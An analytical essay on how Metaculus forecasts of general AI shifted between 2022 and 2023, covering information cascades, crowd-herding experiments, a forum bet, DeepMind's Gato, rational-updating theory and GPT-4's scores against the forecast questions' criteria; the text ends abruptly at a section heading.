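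In an information cascade, people decide one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones decided, until it becomes reasonable to ignore one's own evidence. For example, suppose people in a queue each have to say whether AI will come early or late, and each has a private hint that is right two times in three. The first person's hint points to "early", so she says "early". The second person's hint also points to "early", and he agrees. The third person's hint points to "late", but she can infer two hints for "early" from the previous answers, so the odds still favour "early" by 2 to 1. She says "early", as she would have done whatever her hint was, and so will everyone after her.

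The hundredth answer then adds no information, although it looks like one more vote for "early". In this model, assuming people follow their own hint when the odds are even, the queue gets stuck on the wrong answer one time in five, however long it is. If 101 people wrote down their hints without seeing anyone else's answer, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

A full cascade of this kind is unlikely on Metaculus. Users enter a whole curve, so somebody with private doubts can forecast a somewhat later date than the crowd does, and those doubts still affect the aggregate. But partial copying also distorts the aggregate. If ten people forecast in turn and each enters the midpoint between their own estimate and the average so far, the first person's estimate makes up 35% of the final average instead of the 10% it should.

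#### The fire alarm and its retraction

By 8 April, an anonymous user had posted an appeal urging the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to treat the situation as an emergency. The post, now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), gave a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. The user based this on the past week's papers: PaLM, DALL-E 2, Socratic Models, and a Google project in which a language model chose a robot's next actions. Leong later cited the same papers as the probable cause of the fall on Metaculus.

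The author seems to have known that one opinion could be counted many times. The post invited readers to treat it as one person's badly calibrated reaction if they wished, and addressed its appeal to coordinate to those who had reached the same conclusion independently. Independence is hard to establish in a forum thread, since everyone who replies has read the post first.

In the comments on the post, which called for raising the alarm, one reader remarked that the Metaculus forecast had hardly moved despite the announcements. Another replied that about 18 new forecasts would be enough to shift the median, which had already begun to fall. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) then quoted the post on a widely read economics blog, which brought it to people who didn't follow the forum. Within days the Metaculus question had gained another 56 forecasters. The timing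 fits with their having come from the thread, but doesn't prove it.

Other commenters looked for more mundane explanations. One passed on a suggestion from someone who worked in machine learning that announcements bunch together before the big academic conferences. The commenter could not find a matching deadline, though submissions for NeurIPS, a large conference, opened that week. If the calendar did cause the bunching, three papers in nine days were no stronger evidence of fast progress than the same three papers spread over a season, and a forecaster alarmed by the pace would have been overreacting.

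On 10 April the author retracted the post as "rash and ill-conceived". The author withdrew the call for an alarm, which they now thought unlikely to produce a calculated, concerted effort, but still believed that the news had led people across the field to expect general AI sooner. The author did not withdraw the post's probabilities, so the retraction gave readers no reason to abandon an early date they had taken from it.

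#### An offer to bet

The forum also produced public dissent, and quickly. On 9 April, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the post's claim strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven achievements:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator
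- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run using more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or hardware worth a billion dollars
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles

They would bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen before 2026. For the period up to 2030, they wanted odds of 3 to 1 in their favour, so that a taker would risk $3,000 to win $1,000.

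Critics replied that these terms did not contradict the post. Taking the even bet made sense only for someone who thought it more than 50% likely that at least two of the seven would happen in time, and the longer bet required more than 75%. The post's author had claimed a little over 30%, for a much more drastic outcome. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that their seven tasks fell well short of general AI, so anyone who thought general AI might be near should find them likely. Others objected that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe. The usual remedy is to pay that person at the start and have her repay more if the world survives.

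Despite these faults, the offer gave people a reason to consult their own evidence and showed the forum that two informed people disagreed with the prevailing mood, both of which a cascade normally prevents. The post's author took the even bet. In the queue model, one credible person who announces a strong private hint can break a cascade, because everyone behind her knows that the earlier answers contained only two hints. Yet the Metaculus median kept falling until about 20 April, so either the dissent did not persuade the people entering forecasts or they had reasons of their own.

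The later history of the bet slightly favours the second reading. By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu followed in December. Looking back, Barnett thought that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that the two had made poor predictions, and he was surprised that more people had not bet against them. For instance, he had misremembered the score from random guessing on MMLU as 20%, when it is 25%. So in April 2022, people who checked could have found facts that supported faster progress on benchmarks, though benchmarks are a long way from the dangerous systems in the post.

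### Experiments on crowds that can see themselves

Researchers have measured what happens to a crowd when its members see one another's answers, but they used easier questions than the ones on general AI. Nobody can rerun April 2022 with the community prediction hidden to measure the effect there.

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and split them into twelve groups of twelve. Each student answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. Participants saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, their group's average after each round on another two, and everyone's estimates in their group on the last two. The researchers paid them for accuracy, up to 1.40 francs for an estimate within 10% of the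 truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

The estimates converged when people could see them, and stayed apart when they could not. The error of the group as a whole hardly changed. A short identity explains how both can be true:

(truth − average)² = mean of (truth − estimate)² − mean of (estimate − average)²

The left side is the crowd's error, and the right side is the average error of its members minus the diversity of their estimates. If two people guess 4 and 12 when the truth is 10, their average is 8 and the crowd's error is 4. The average individual error is 20 and the diversity is 16. If they then move towards each other, to 7 and 9, the individual error falls to 5 and the diversity to 1. Both guesses are now closer to the truth, but the crowd's error is still 4.

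The two guesses also no longer have the true value between them. Lorenz and colleagues measured this effect by ranking the twelve estimates and counting how far in from the edge the true value fell, from 6 for the exact middle to 0 for outside the range. Seeing other people's estimates lowered the score by about one, and participants also became more confident. An outsider could easily mistake the close agreement of such a confident group for knowledge.

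People moved towards the displayed number even when it was a poor estimate. A few wild guesses often made the average far too high. The average of all first guesses about the murders was 838, when the true number was 198. Most participants had guessed too low, so moving towards a high average happened to make the groups that saw averages slightly more accurate.

#### Forecasts of company earnings

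Forecasters on Metaculus were reading new papers, whereas a student who guesses the length of the Swiss-Italian border five times gets no new information between rounds except from the other students. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) covers a situation closer to that of Metaculus. It studies Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other members of the public forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Estimize users, like those on Metaculus, mostly competed for points and recognition. Before forecasting, they could open a page that showed the current consensus and everyone else's forecasts.

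The site logged every click, so the researchers knew who had looked at the page. They examined 2,147 earnings announcements by 730 firms between 2012 and 2015. Users who had looked relied less on their own information and made more accurate individual forecasts, but the consensus was less accurate when more people had looked. Mistakes in the early forecasts tended to remain in the final consensus because later users had built on them.

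People who choose to look may differ from people who don't, so the researchers ran an experiment with the company in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, they hid the page from randomly chosen users, collected a blind forecast, then restored the page and let the users revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the consensus of the revised ones for 10 stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. The pilot was small, but the result convinced the company to hide the consensus from everyone in November 2015. Over the following year, its consensus became more accurate.

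Da and Huang also found a result relevant to Alexander's worry about a persuasive member of the group. The Estimize users whose forecasts were most widely read were no more accurate than average, yet when they went above or below the consensus, the final consensus tended to follow them. Da and Huang could measure accuracy because every company eventually reports its earnings, but nobody could check whether the widely read people on Metaculus deserved their influence.

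#### When influence helps

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, tested several ways of showing people the crowd's answers. Nearly 2,000 people answered questions from a set of 1,000 on 50 topics, from dog breeds to election results. Some participants saw the three most recent answers, some saw the three most confident ones, and some saw the consensus so far, which for numerical questions was the median. The first two displays made little difference to the crowd's accuracy, but showing a consensus, as Metaculus does, made it worse.

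In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that letting a few people influence the rest can make a group's average estimate better or worse, depending on how the first, independent estimates are spread. It makes the average worse when those estimates form a symmetrical bell. When most are low and a few are enormous, it tends to improve the average by pulling the group away from the wildest guesses.

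Forecasts of general AI probably belong to the second type, since some people expect it within a few years and others in the next century. If so, a little herding might have improved the Metaculus date. The benefit would be small, though, because Metaculus reports a median, which doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are. Even without herding, the site's formula gives some forecasters more influence than others, so with 354 forecasters it cancels out individual errors only about as well as a plain average of 70 people.

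### Why copying can be sensible

A newcomer can have good reason to copy the crowd. In the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, the crowd's answer to a single question was on average better than those of about 65% of individuals, and over a whole topic the crowd did better than about 85%. Somebody who has no special knowledge of AI and wants to be accurate should therefore start from the crowd's forecast and depart from it only for a good reason. Estimize users who looked at the consensus became more accurate by doing so.

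However, this makes the aggregate worse. Da and Huang note that overconfident users, who trust their own information more than they should, can improve the aggregate. A stubborn forecaster who is somewhat worse than the crowd may still contribute information that the crowd lacks.

But copying the median shown on the page, which was 2043 in early April, cannot explain why the date fell. A newcomer who deferred to it would have entered a date near 2043, and seventy such newcomers would have kept the median where it was. In the experiments, too, people's estimates gathered around the figure they could see, and this kind of herding makes a forecast slow to change.

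For herding to bring the date down, the newcomers must have been following something other than the displayed median. They could have taken their dates from LessWrong, as Alexander feared, or extrapolated from the median's fall. Someone who sees the median go from 2043 to 2039 in a week might reasonably conclude that informed people are changing their minds and that the median has not caught up, and so enter 2033. If the next visitor sees the median drop further and reasons the same way, she is treating the first visitor's guess as evidence about AI.

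Once the date had fallen, forecasters who deferred to the median on the page helped to keep it early, whereas before they had helped to keep it late. A newcomer who arrived on 20 April and copied the median entered 2032, which helped to keep it there whether or not the original reasons for the fall were good.

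## May to September 2022: Gato, a partial recovery and a dispute about predictable revisions

On 20 April 2022, the forecast date for the weaker question was 2032. Three weeks later DeepMind published Gato, which was more directly relevant to the question's criteria than any of the spring's papers, and the forecast moved earlier again. By September the stronger question's date had moved most of the way back to its April value. On LessWrong, people argued over whether these revisions were predictable, and whether forecasters who revise in a predictable direction are making a mistake.

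### One network for games, chat and a robot arm

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) described Gato, a single neural network that played Atari games, captioned photographs, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It could do more kinds of task than PaLM, which could only produce text, or DALL-E 2, which could only produce images.

To make this possible, the researchers turned all the data into one stream of tokens. They converted pieces of words into whole numbers, as in any language model, and did the same with the buttons of an Atari joystick. They sorted continuous quantities, such as the force at a robot's joint, into 1,024 numbered bins, and cut pictures into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Gato learned to predict the next token from the ones before it, and only its errors on text and actions counted in training. In a game, it receives the screen and produces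 a token, which a program converts into a button press, and then it receives the next screen. The researchers usually gave it a recorded demonstration first to indicate the task.

DeepMind trained specialist programs by trial and error, most of them on a single task, and Gato learned to imitate recordings of what they did. On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, it got at least halfway from random play to the specialist's score. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. In conversation, its replies were usually relevant but "often superficial or factually incorrect".

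On the published results, Gato passed none of the weaker question's four tests. Reed and colleagues reported no scores on SAT mathematics or Winograd sentences, and Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 23 games. The question also requires a system to learn that game in less than 100 hours of play. The specialist agents that Gato copied had each played for 200 million steps, or more than 900 hours at 60 frames a second, even if a step is only one frame.

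Unlike the spring's language models, Gato did have the property required by the "unified" clause. Reed and colleagues knew of no earlier case of one modern network trained at scale on hundreds of vision, language and control tasks. They had kept Gato small, at 1.2 billion parameters, so that it could control a robot in real time. PaLM had 450 times as many. Performance rose steadily across the three sizes they tried, and a network of Gato's size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 of 51 games. A larger Gato would therefore probably have done much better.

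Other results in the paper were less encouraging. The researchers kept four tasks out of training, then tested how quickly a smaller version of Gato could learn them from a few demonstrations. Its broad training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing, where a network trained from scratch seemed to do better. That was a reason to doubt that such a system would soon learn Montezuma's Revenge.

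Gato's control of a robot arm was the part relevant to the stronger question. Gato could stack a red block on a blue one about as reliably as a program built only for that task. After 500 human demonstrations of a new task, stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded in 60% of attempts. This was real progress in robotics, but far short of assembling a model Ferrari, as the question required.

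### One forecaster's reasons

In the discussion that Jotto999 (2022) started on 20 May with *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, David Johnston explained why Gato had changed his forecast on the question. His main doubt had been whether anyone would try to combine "wordy things" and game playing in a single system. If laboratories never found the combination exciting, the question could stay open long after a determined team could have settled it. Gato combined the two. Johnston had been at 2034 when the community was at 2042, and he moved to 2026 after Gato. He added that he tended to defer somewhat to the community.

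His reasoning separates the year in which a laboratory could build a qualifying system if it tried from the delay before one tries. Suppose he expected laboratories to have the ability by 2026 and then wait eight years to try (this split is invented, since he gave only the totals). Gato would then remove the delay without changing the 2026 estimate. A forecaster could therefore learn nothing from Gato about what neural networks can do and still have good reason to move the date eight years earlier.

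The argument is weaker for the stronger question. Gato showed that a laboratory was interested in combining language with robotics, but the larger obstacle for that question was that robots could not do the work.

Johnston's comment is also first-hand evidence that someone already forecasting on the question changed his mind, which the forecaster counts from April could not provide. His deference to the crowd can't explain the change, because the community's date had been 2032 in April and deferring to it would have moved his forecast later than 2026. But he is only one person, and people who explain their forecasts in public may think harder about them than most forecasters do.

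### Down to 2036 and back to 2043

Few dated readings survive from these months. Yudkowsky wrote that the May fall was about as large as the April fall he had remarked on, which was about five years. If he meant the weaker question both times, its date went from 2032 to about 2027. His colleague Rob Bensinger mentioned a move from 2052 to 2035. That was probably on the stronger question, since no recorded date for the weaker one is later than 2047.

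A commenter called artifex reported in the same thread that the "general AI" forecast was 28 June 2036 "at one time in July" 2022 and 30 July 2043 in September. Both dates are too late for the weaker question, so they must belong to the stronger one. The Decoder's figure of mid-2057 for July 2022 is therefore almost certainly wrong. The stronger question's forecast had been 2045 on 20 April, so it moved about nine years earlier and then about seven years later. Artifex chose these readings to show how far the date could swing, and the July one may be a low that lasted only a few days.

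Nobody in the thread explained the recovery. The passage of time could account for about two months of it. News of slow AI progress would explain a larger shift, but the summer's news was mostly of advances. At the end of June, Google announced Minerva, a version of PaLM that solved half of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark.

Metaculus may have changed the question's wording during the summer. Jotto999 mentioned that the question had contained ambiguities that made it impossible to settle, and that Matthew Barnett had proposed fixes. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, quoted a proposal to replace the first criterion with the two-hour adversarial Turing test that is now part of the stronger question. If Metaculus adopted this proposal that summer, forecasters who read the new text had a reason to enter later dates. However, the date of the edit is unknown, and the reference to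 a "circa-2021" model car suggests that Metaculus had rewritten at least some of the criteria before the summer.

Turnover among forecasters is a more likely cause, as it was for the weaker question's climb after the excitement over GPT-3. The people impressed by Gato probably visited the page in May. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, the more typical visitors of a quiet August would soon have had more influence on the result.

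The remaining possibility is that forecasters overreacted to Gato in May, thought again, and took part of the revision back.

### The dispute over predictable revisions

Yudkowsky had started the argument on 18 April, before Gato. He wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule) means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that you took six years earlier. He wondered whether a Metaculus forecast of where this forecast would stand in three years would be saner. On 12 May he added that other people needed strange inputs to reach conclusions they could have worked out for themselves, and that he had not changed his own view.

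Metaculus had already asked people to predict what top forecasters would expect on 1 July 2022, which was roughly the kind of forecast he wondered about. The median answer was about five years too late, so asking people to predict the forecast had not produced a more sensible date.

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* objected that Yudkowsky had published nothing anyone could score. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, declines to say when, and takes credit each time the market falls. A track record needs enough forecasts to rule out luck, each made in advance, with a probability, about an event clear enough for people to agree whether it happened. Yudkowsky had no such forecasts on Metaculus, although he had made public bets about AI with the economist Bryan Caplan and with Paul Christiano.

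Yudkowsky had said earlier that he held back from stating a forecast because he thought naming particular years damages thinking, feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and worried about the effect on other people's mental health. He conceded only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that a very uncertain forecaster can publish a very wide distribution, and that people get better at stating probabilities with practice. By April 2022 both Metaculus medians were also before 2050, so Yudkowsky no longer differed from the forecasters he was criticising on the one figure he had given.

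Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his April question had implied a prediction that Metaculus's forecast would move again within three years. It had moved by the same amount within a month, and he claimed this as a successful advance prediction, "if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking or, more likely, everyone would have forgotten the remark.

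Artifex argued that the prediction deserved little credit even if he had made it, because the median was so volatile that most Metaculus users would have predicted the same. Artifex gave an 80% chance that the date would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five years in the same period. Both could happen because the date swung so widely, and both soon did. The date rose from June 2036 to July 2043, and had fallen back to March 2038 when artifex checked again.

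Some arithmetic supports this. If an ordinary forecaster gives an event 80% and it happens, a forecaster who was certain of it did better by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If the ordinary forecaster had given it 5%, the factor would be 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

#### The part that others defended

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes AI forecasts himself, agreed that Yudkowsky was being obnoxious and had barely any track record. But he thought it was right to criticise Metaculus for moving so far on Gato. In his view, Gato just combined components that had been published over the previous few years, so the forecasters should have moved earlier. Kokotajlo also believed his own forecasts of general AI were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but still thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him.

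Zack Davis suggested that the "six years" began in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. In his reading, Yudkowsky concluded then that deep learning works, while the forecasters reached the same conclusion only in 2022, after seeing DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato. Davis too found the sneering infuriating.

Kokotajlo and Johnston could both be right. Gato may have contained no new ideas and still have shown, for the first time, that a leading laboratory wanted to build the odd combination of abilities that the weaker question requires. Kokotajlo's criticism applies better to the stronger question, where the obstacle was whether laboratories could build such a system.

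Yudkowsky's word "predictable" is harder to defend, because the dates sometimes got later. A commenter called MondSemmel explained the word as meaning that the dates kept getting earlier, whereas a rational forecast would move in both directions. But the weaker question went from 2032 to 2047 in the fourteen months after August 2020, and the stronger question's date became later by seven years in the summer after Yudkowsky's remark. He did better over his own three-year horizon. In January 2025 the weaker question stood at December 2026, more than five years earlier than its date when he wrote.

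### Contradictions between the questions

Artifex conceded that Metaculus's AI forecasts were full of glaring inconsistencies. One AI question had harder criteria than another but an earlier median date, which is inconsistent if every system that passes the harder tests also passes the easier ones. Another forecast gave a 4% chance that general AI had already arrived. On a third question, forecasters put 14% on an outcome beyond the end of the scale, although the rules excluded it.

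When the stronger question stood at 2038, forum users also noticed a possible inconsistency with two other Metaculus forecasts. The weaker question stood at about 2027, and forecasters expected a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, only about ten months after the first AGI. If "the first AGI" means the weaker kind, the superintelligence should exist by about 2028 and could presumably assemble a model car, as the stronger question requires, so that question should have stood at 2028 too. If the phrase means the stronger kind, the forecasts are compatible, since the robotics might take another decade. One user replied that people had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice before and that it remained.

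Metaculus users can't trade against such a contradiction, so nothing forces the two forecasts to converge. Artifex attributed the contradictions to a lack of effort. The site had thousands of questions, each with a long text to read, and only 601 users with more than 1,000 points. One user had reached exactly 1,000 by forecasting on six questions, which artifex thought took less than an hour. If this explanation is right, errors are easy to find, and finding them doesn't make someone a better forecaster than the volunteers who left them.

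The community prediction is therefore not one person's coherent opinion, so the standards for how a rational person should revise a forecast may not apply to it.

### What a rational forecaster cannot predict

Those standards come from a theorem. A rational forecaster's expected future probability for a fixed event equals her present one:

E[p(tomorrow), given what she knows today] = p(today).

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. If a forecaster expected tomorrow's news to raise her probability on average, she would already have a reason to raise it today.

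The rule concerns the average, so she can still predict which direction is more likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay on how worried people should be about AI. A reader thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be alarmingly clever. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so her probability today must be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. There is an 80% chance that her probability will rise to 50% and a 20% chance that it will fall all the way to 10%, but the average is still 42%.

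The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as "a system passes the stronger question's tests by the end of 2040". A median date is not a probability, and it can drift predictably. For example, a forecaster who gives general AI the same 5.6% chance of arriving every year always has a median twelve years away. In 2022 her median is 2034. If no such system has appeared a year later, it is 2035, as she knew in advance it would be. The rule does hold for her probability that the system arrives by 2034. That probability starts at 50%, and after a year it is 100% if the system has arrived (a 5.6% chance) and 47% if it hasn't. The weighted average is 0.056 × 100% + 0.944 × 47%, which is still 50%. Her median, however, is expected to move about four months later over the year, even when the average includes the cases where the system arrives.

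A move to an earlier median can also be foreseeable. Suppose a forecaster puts 45% on general AI by 2035 and 55% on the years after 2080. She expects a research result next year that has an 80% chance of raising the 45% to 52% and a 20% chance of cutting it to 17%. The weighted average is still 45%, as it should be, but there is an 80% chance that her median will jump from after 2080 to before 2035. So Yudkowsky could have been right that the median would keep falling, even if the forecasters had broken no rule.

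Carlsmith uses the theorem to show that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. He says people break this rule when they expect better AI in the abstract but only believe it at a gut level once they use the new model, much as recruits who knew the trenches would be terrible were still unprepared for them. Forecasters who react like this will move their dates earlier at each release, even if they predicted it. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint, and Carlsmith admits to having made the mistake himself.

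### Measuring the movement

One can test for such mistakes without knowing what the right forecast was. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove that for a rational forecaster, the expected movement of a belief over any period equals the expected fall in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A person who keeps changing her mind by large amounts without becoming more certain is probably overreacting.

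Their example uses two fair coins, tossed one after the other, and the event that both land heads. The probability starts at 1/4, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0, and the movement is (1/4)² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the uncertainty at the start.

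Applying this to Metaculus requires turning medians into probabilities for a fixed event. The stronger question's lower quartile and median on 20 April, 2032 and 2045, imply a little under 2% per year between those dates. Assume that the density stayed at that level all summer:

| Reading in 2022 | Median date | Chance of general AI by mid-2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 2045 | about 33% |
| July | June 2036 | 50% |
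| September | July 2043 | about 36% |

The movement is 0.17² + 0.14², or about 0.05. Uncertainty should have fallen by a similar amount, but it rose slightly, from 0.22 to 0.23. A rational forecaster who starts at 33% expects a total movement of 0.22 before the question is settled, so the movement in these five months was over a fifth of what she should expect in fourteen years.

This is only weak evidence that the forecasters were irrational. In the coin example, too, half of all sequences show more movement than the average. For a single series that starts at 33%, the tighter of the limits Augenblick and Rabin derive is about 2.5, which a rational forecaster would exceed at most 5% of the time. Reaching it would take about fifty summers like that of 2022. Carlsmith's kind of limit leads to the same conclusion. A rational forecaster at 33% has at most a 33/50 (66%) chance of reaching 50%,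 and then at most a 50/64 (78%) chance of falling back to 36%. In April, a rational forecaster could therefore have given the whole swing a probability as high as 52%.

Using the dates themselves would not help. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however much it swings, can be very likely for some rational forecaster, because the values have no fixed scale. Medians have the same problem, since a small shift of probability can move them by decades.

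Random error in a reported belief also always adds to the measured movement, even if no individual forecaster overreacts. It adds twice the variance of the error at each step. If turnover among the newest forecasters makes the community's 33% vary independently each week with a standard deviation of five percentage points, twenty weeks add 20 × 2 × 0.05² = 0.10, twice the movement in the table.

### Was it recency bias?

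Recency bias would produce a more specific pattern than excess movement. Forecasters would overreact to news and then move back, even though nothing had contradicted it. Augenblick and Rabin note that when people correct an error in the next period, it is probably better to test whether each revision tends to reverse the previous one. But that test needs many revisions, and the 2022 readings contain only one clear reversal.

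There is good evidence that forecasters elsewhere behave like this. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, which was more than reasonable amounts of reporting error could explain. People whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair passed the same test once the researchers had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Metaculus users, who can't trade against one another's mistakes, are more like the geopolitical forecasters.

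Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, analyse a possible mechanism, in which people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs, so that their new beliefs reflect the most recent signals. Consider a forecaster at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, who sees evidence that should double the odds. She ought to move to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. If she gives her earlier belief only half its weight, by taking the square root of the old odds, she starts from odds of 1 to 2 and ends at even odds, or 50%.

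In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Both complaints about Metaculus could therefore be true. Its users may have overreacted to each new system, including Gato, and underreacted to the long run of results showing that larger networks do better, which Yudkowsky thought they should have taken into account years before.

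The recovery on the stronger question fits this account. The date regained about seven of the nine years it had lost since April, with no bad news to explain the change, and Gato was weak evidence about that question's harder criteria. Gato was more relevant to the weaker question, where the few available figures show no comparable rebound. The date there was about 2027 after the fall in May and about 2027 again when the stronger question's date was 2038. The only figure in between is June 2030, which top forecasters gave on 1 July. If the forecasters had simply been excited by the news in May and then calmed down, both dates should have recovered.

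Turnover among forecasters would produce the same rise from 2036 to 2043. Only individual users' dated forecasts could distinguish the two explanations, as with the fall in April. The recovery is evidence that forecasters reconsidered Gato only if the people who entered early dates in May came back and entered later ones.

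## November 2022 to July 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the second fall

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and anyone could use it for free. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, the forecast dates on both Metaculus questions were earlier than in any previous reading.

### The dates before and after

Hadshar's post, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives medians of 2028 on the weaker question and 2040 on the stronger one for 31 October 2022. Roser (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, also gives a median of 2040 for November 2022, from 315 forecasters.

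Chris Leong posted the next forecasts on 24 March 2023 in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, with the weaker question's date a little over two years away and the stronger question's about ten. In mid-July, The Decoder reported January 2026 for the weaker question, from 747 forecasters, and October 2031 for the stronger one. *Big Ideas 2024*, a report by the American investment firm ARK Invest, has a chart using data up to 3 January 2024, in which the last forecast is eight years until the stronger kind of system.

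| Date of reading | Weaker question | Stronger question | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 315 on the stronger (November) |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | |
| Mid-July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 747 on the weaker |
| 3 January 2024 | | about 2032 | |

By late March the forecast date had moved about three years earlier for the weaker question and about seven years earlier for the stronger one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between the first two readings in the table, so we can't tell from these readings how much of the fall followed each release. The creator of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* copied another date for the weaker question, 18 October 2025, from Metaculus when opening that market. It would fit between the March and July readings, but the market's opening date is unknown.

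This fall lasted, whereas the stronger question's date had recovered most of its earlier fall within months of Gato's release. Thirteen months after ChatGPT's release, the stronger question's date was still about 2032. The weaker question's date moved about half a year later between March and July 2023, little more than the four months that had passed. If forecasters had overreacted to the releases and then calmed down, the dates should have rebounded, but in 2023 they hardly did.

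New forecasters could still have produced the whole change. The weaker question had 354 forecasters on 12 April 2022 and 747 fifteen months later. If none of the original 354 had returned, Metaculus's weighting would have left them with about 0.01% of the total weight. Some surely did return, but the July date mainly reflected the most recent forecasts, with the newest 27 holding about 40% of the weight.

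### GPT-4 against the eight tests

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for three of the eight tests in the two questions, and for programming problems similar to those in a fourth. It also gives GPT-3.5's scores, which indicate what the models behind ChatGPT could already do.

| Test | Required | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Position in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weaker question* | | | | |
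| Turing test, Loebner type | reliable pass | no result | no result | untested |
| Winogrande | 90% | 81.6% | 87.5% | nearly met |
| SAT mathematics | 600 | 590 | 700 | score met, conditions unproven |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24 rooms | no result | no result | untouched |
| *Stronger question* | | | | |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | one pass | no result | no result | untested |
| Model car assembly | one success | no result | no result | untouched |
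| MMLU | 90%, no subject under 75% | 70.0% | 86.4% | average nearly met |
| APPS, interview level | 90% | no result | no result | far off, judging by similar problems |

#### The school exam and the ambiguous sentences

GPT-4's SAT score of 700 put it at about the 89th percentile, above the 75th that the question requires. But the question also requires the system to work from pictures of the exam pages, and OpenAI supplied images only for the problems that needed them. The training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which is harder to check because OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it had assembled that data. OpenAI said that it had done no specific training for the exams, that a minority of the problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data, and that it had rerun each exam without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores.

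The best previous score on Winogrande was PaLM's 85.1%, and GPT-4 closed about half of the remaining gap to 90%. OpenAI measured GPT-4's Winogrande and MMLU scores before the final training that turned the model into an assistant. The SAT score came from the finished assistant, whereas a strict committee would want all the results from one system.

#### The game

The report contains nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. GPT-4 could accept an image of the screen, which PaLM could not, and a program could have turned GPT-4's text into joystick moves. But the question requires a system to learn the game in under 100 hours, and OpenAI lists as a limitation that GPT-4 "does not learn from experience".

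The independent researcher Andy Matuschak was more optimistic. In his notes he calls GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and is fairly confident that a specially trained version could pass the weaker question's other three tests at once. He worried that the model answered too slowly to play the game in real time, though he thought it might manage on a dedicated machine if each move needed only one token. Even if it could play fast enough, it is unclear how a model he calls amnesiac would get better at the game over its 100 hours. A trader on the Manifold market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 for this reason, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system.

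#### Knowledge and programming

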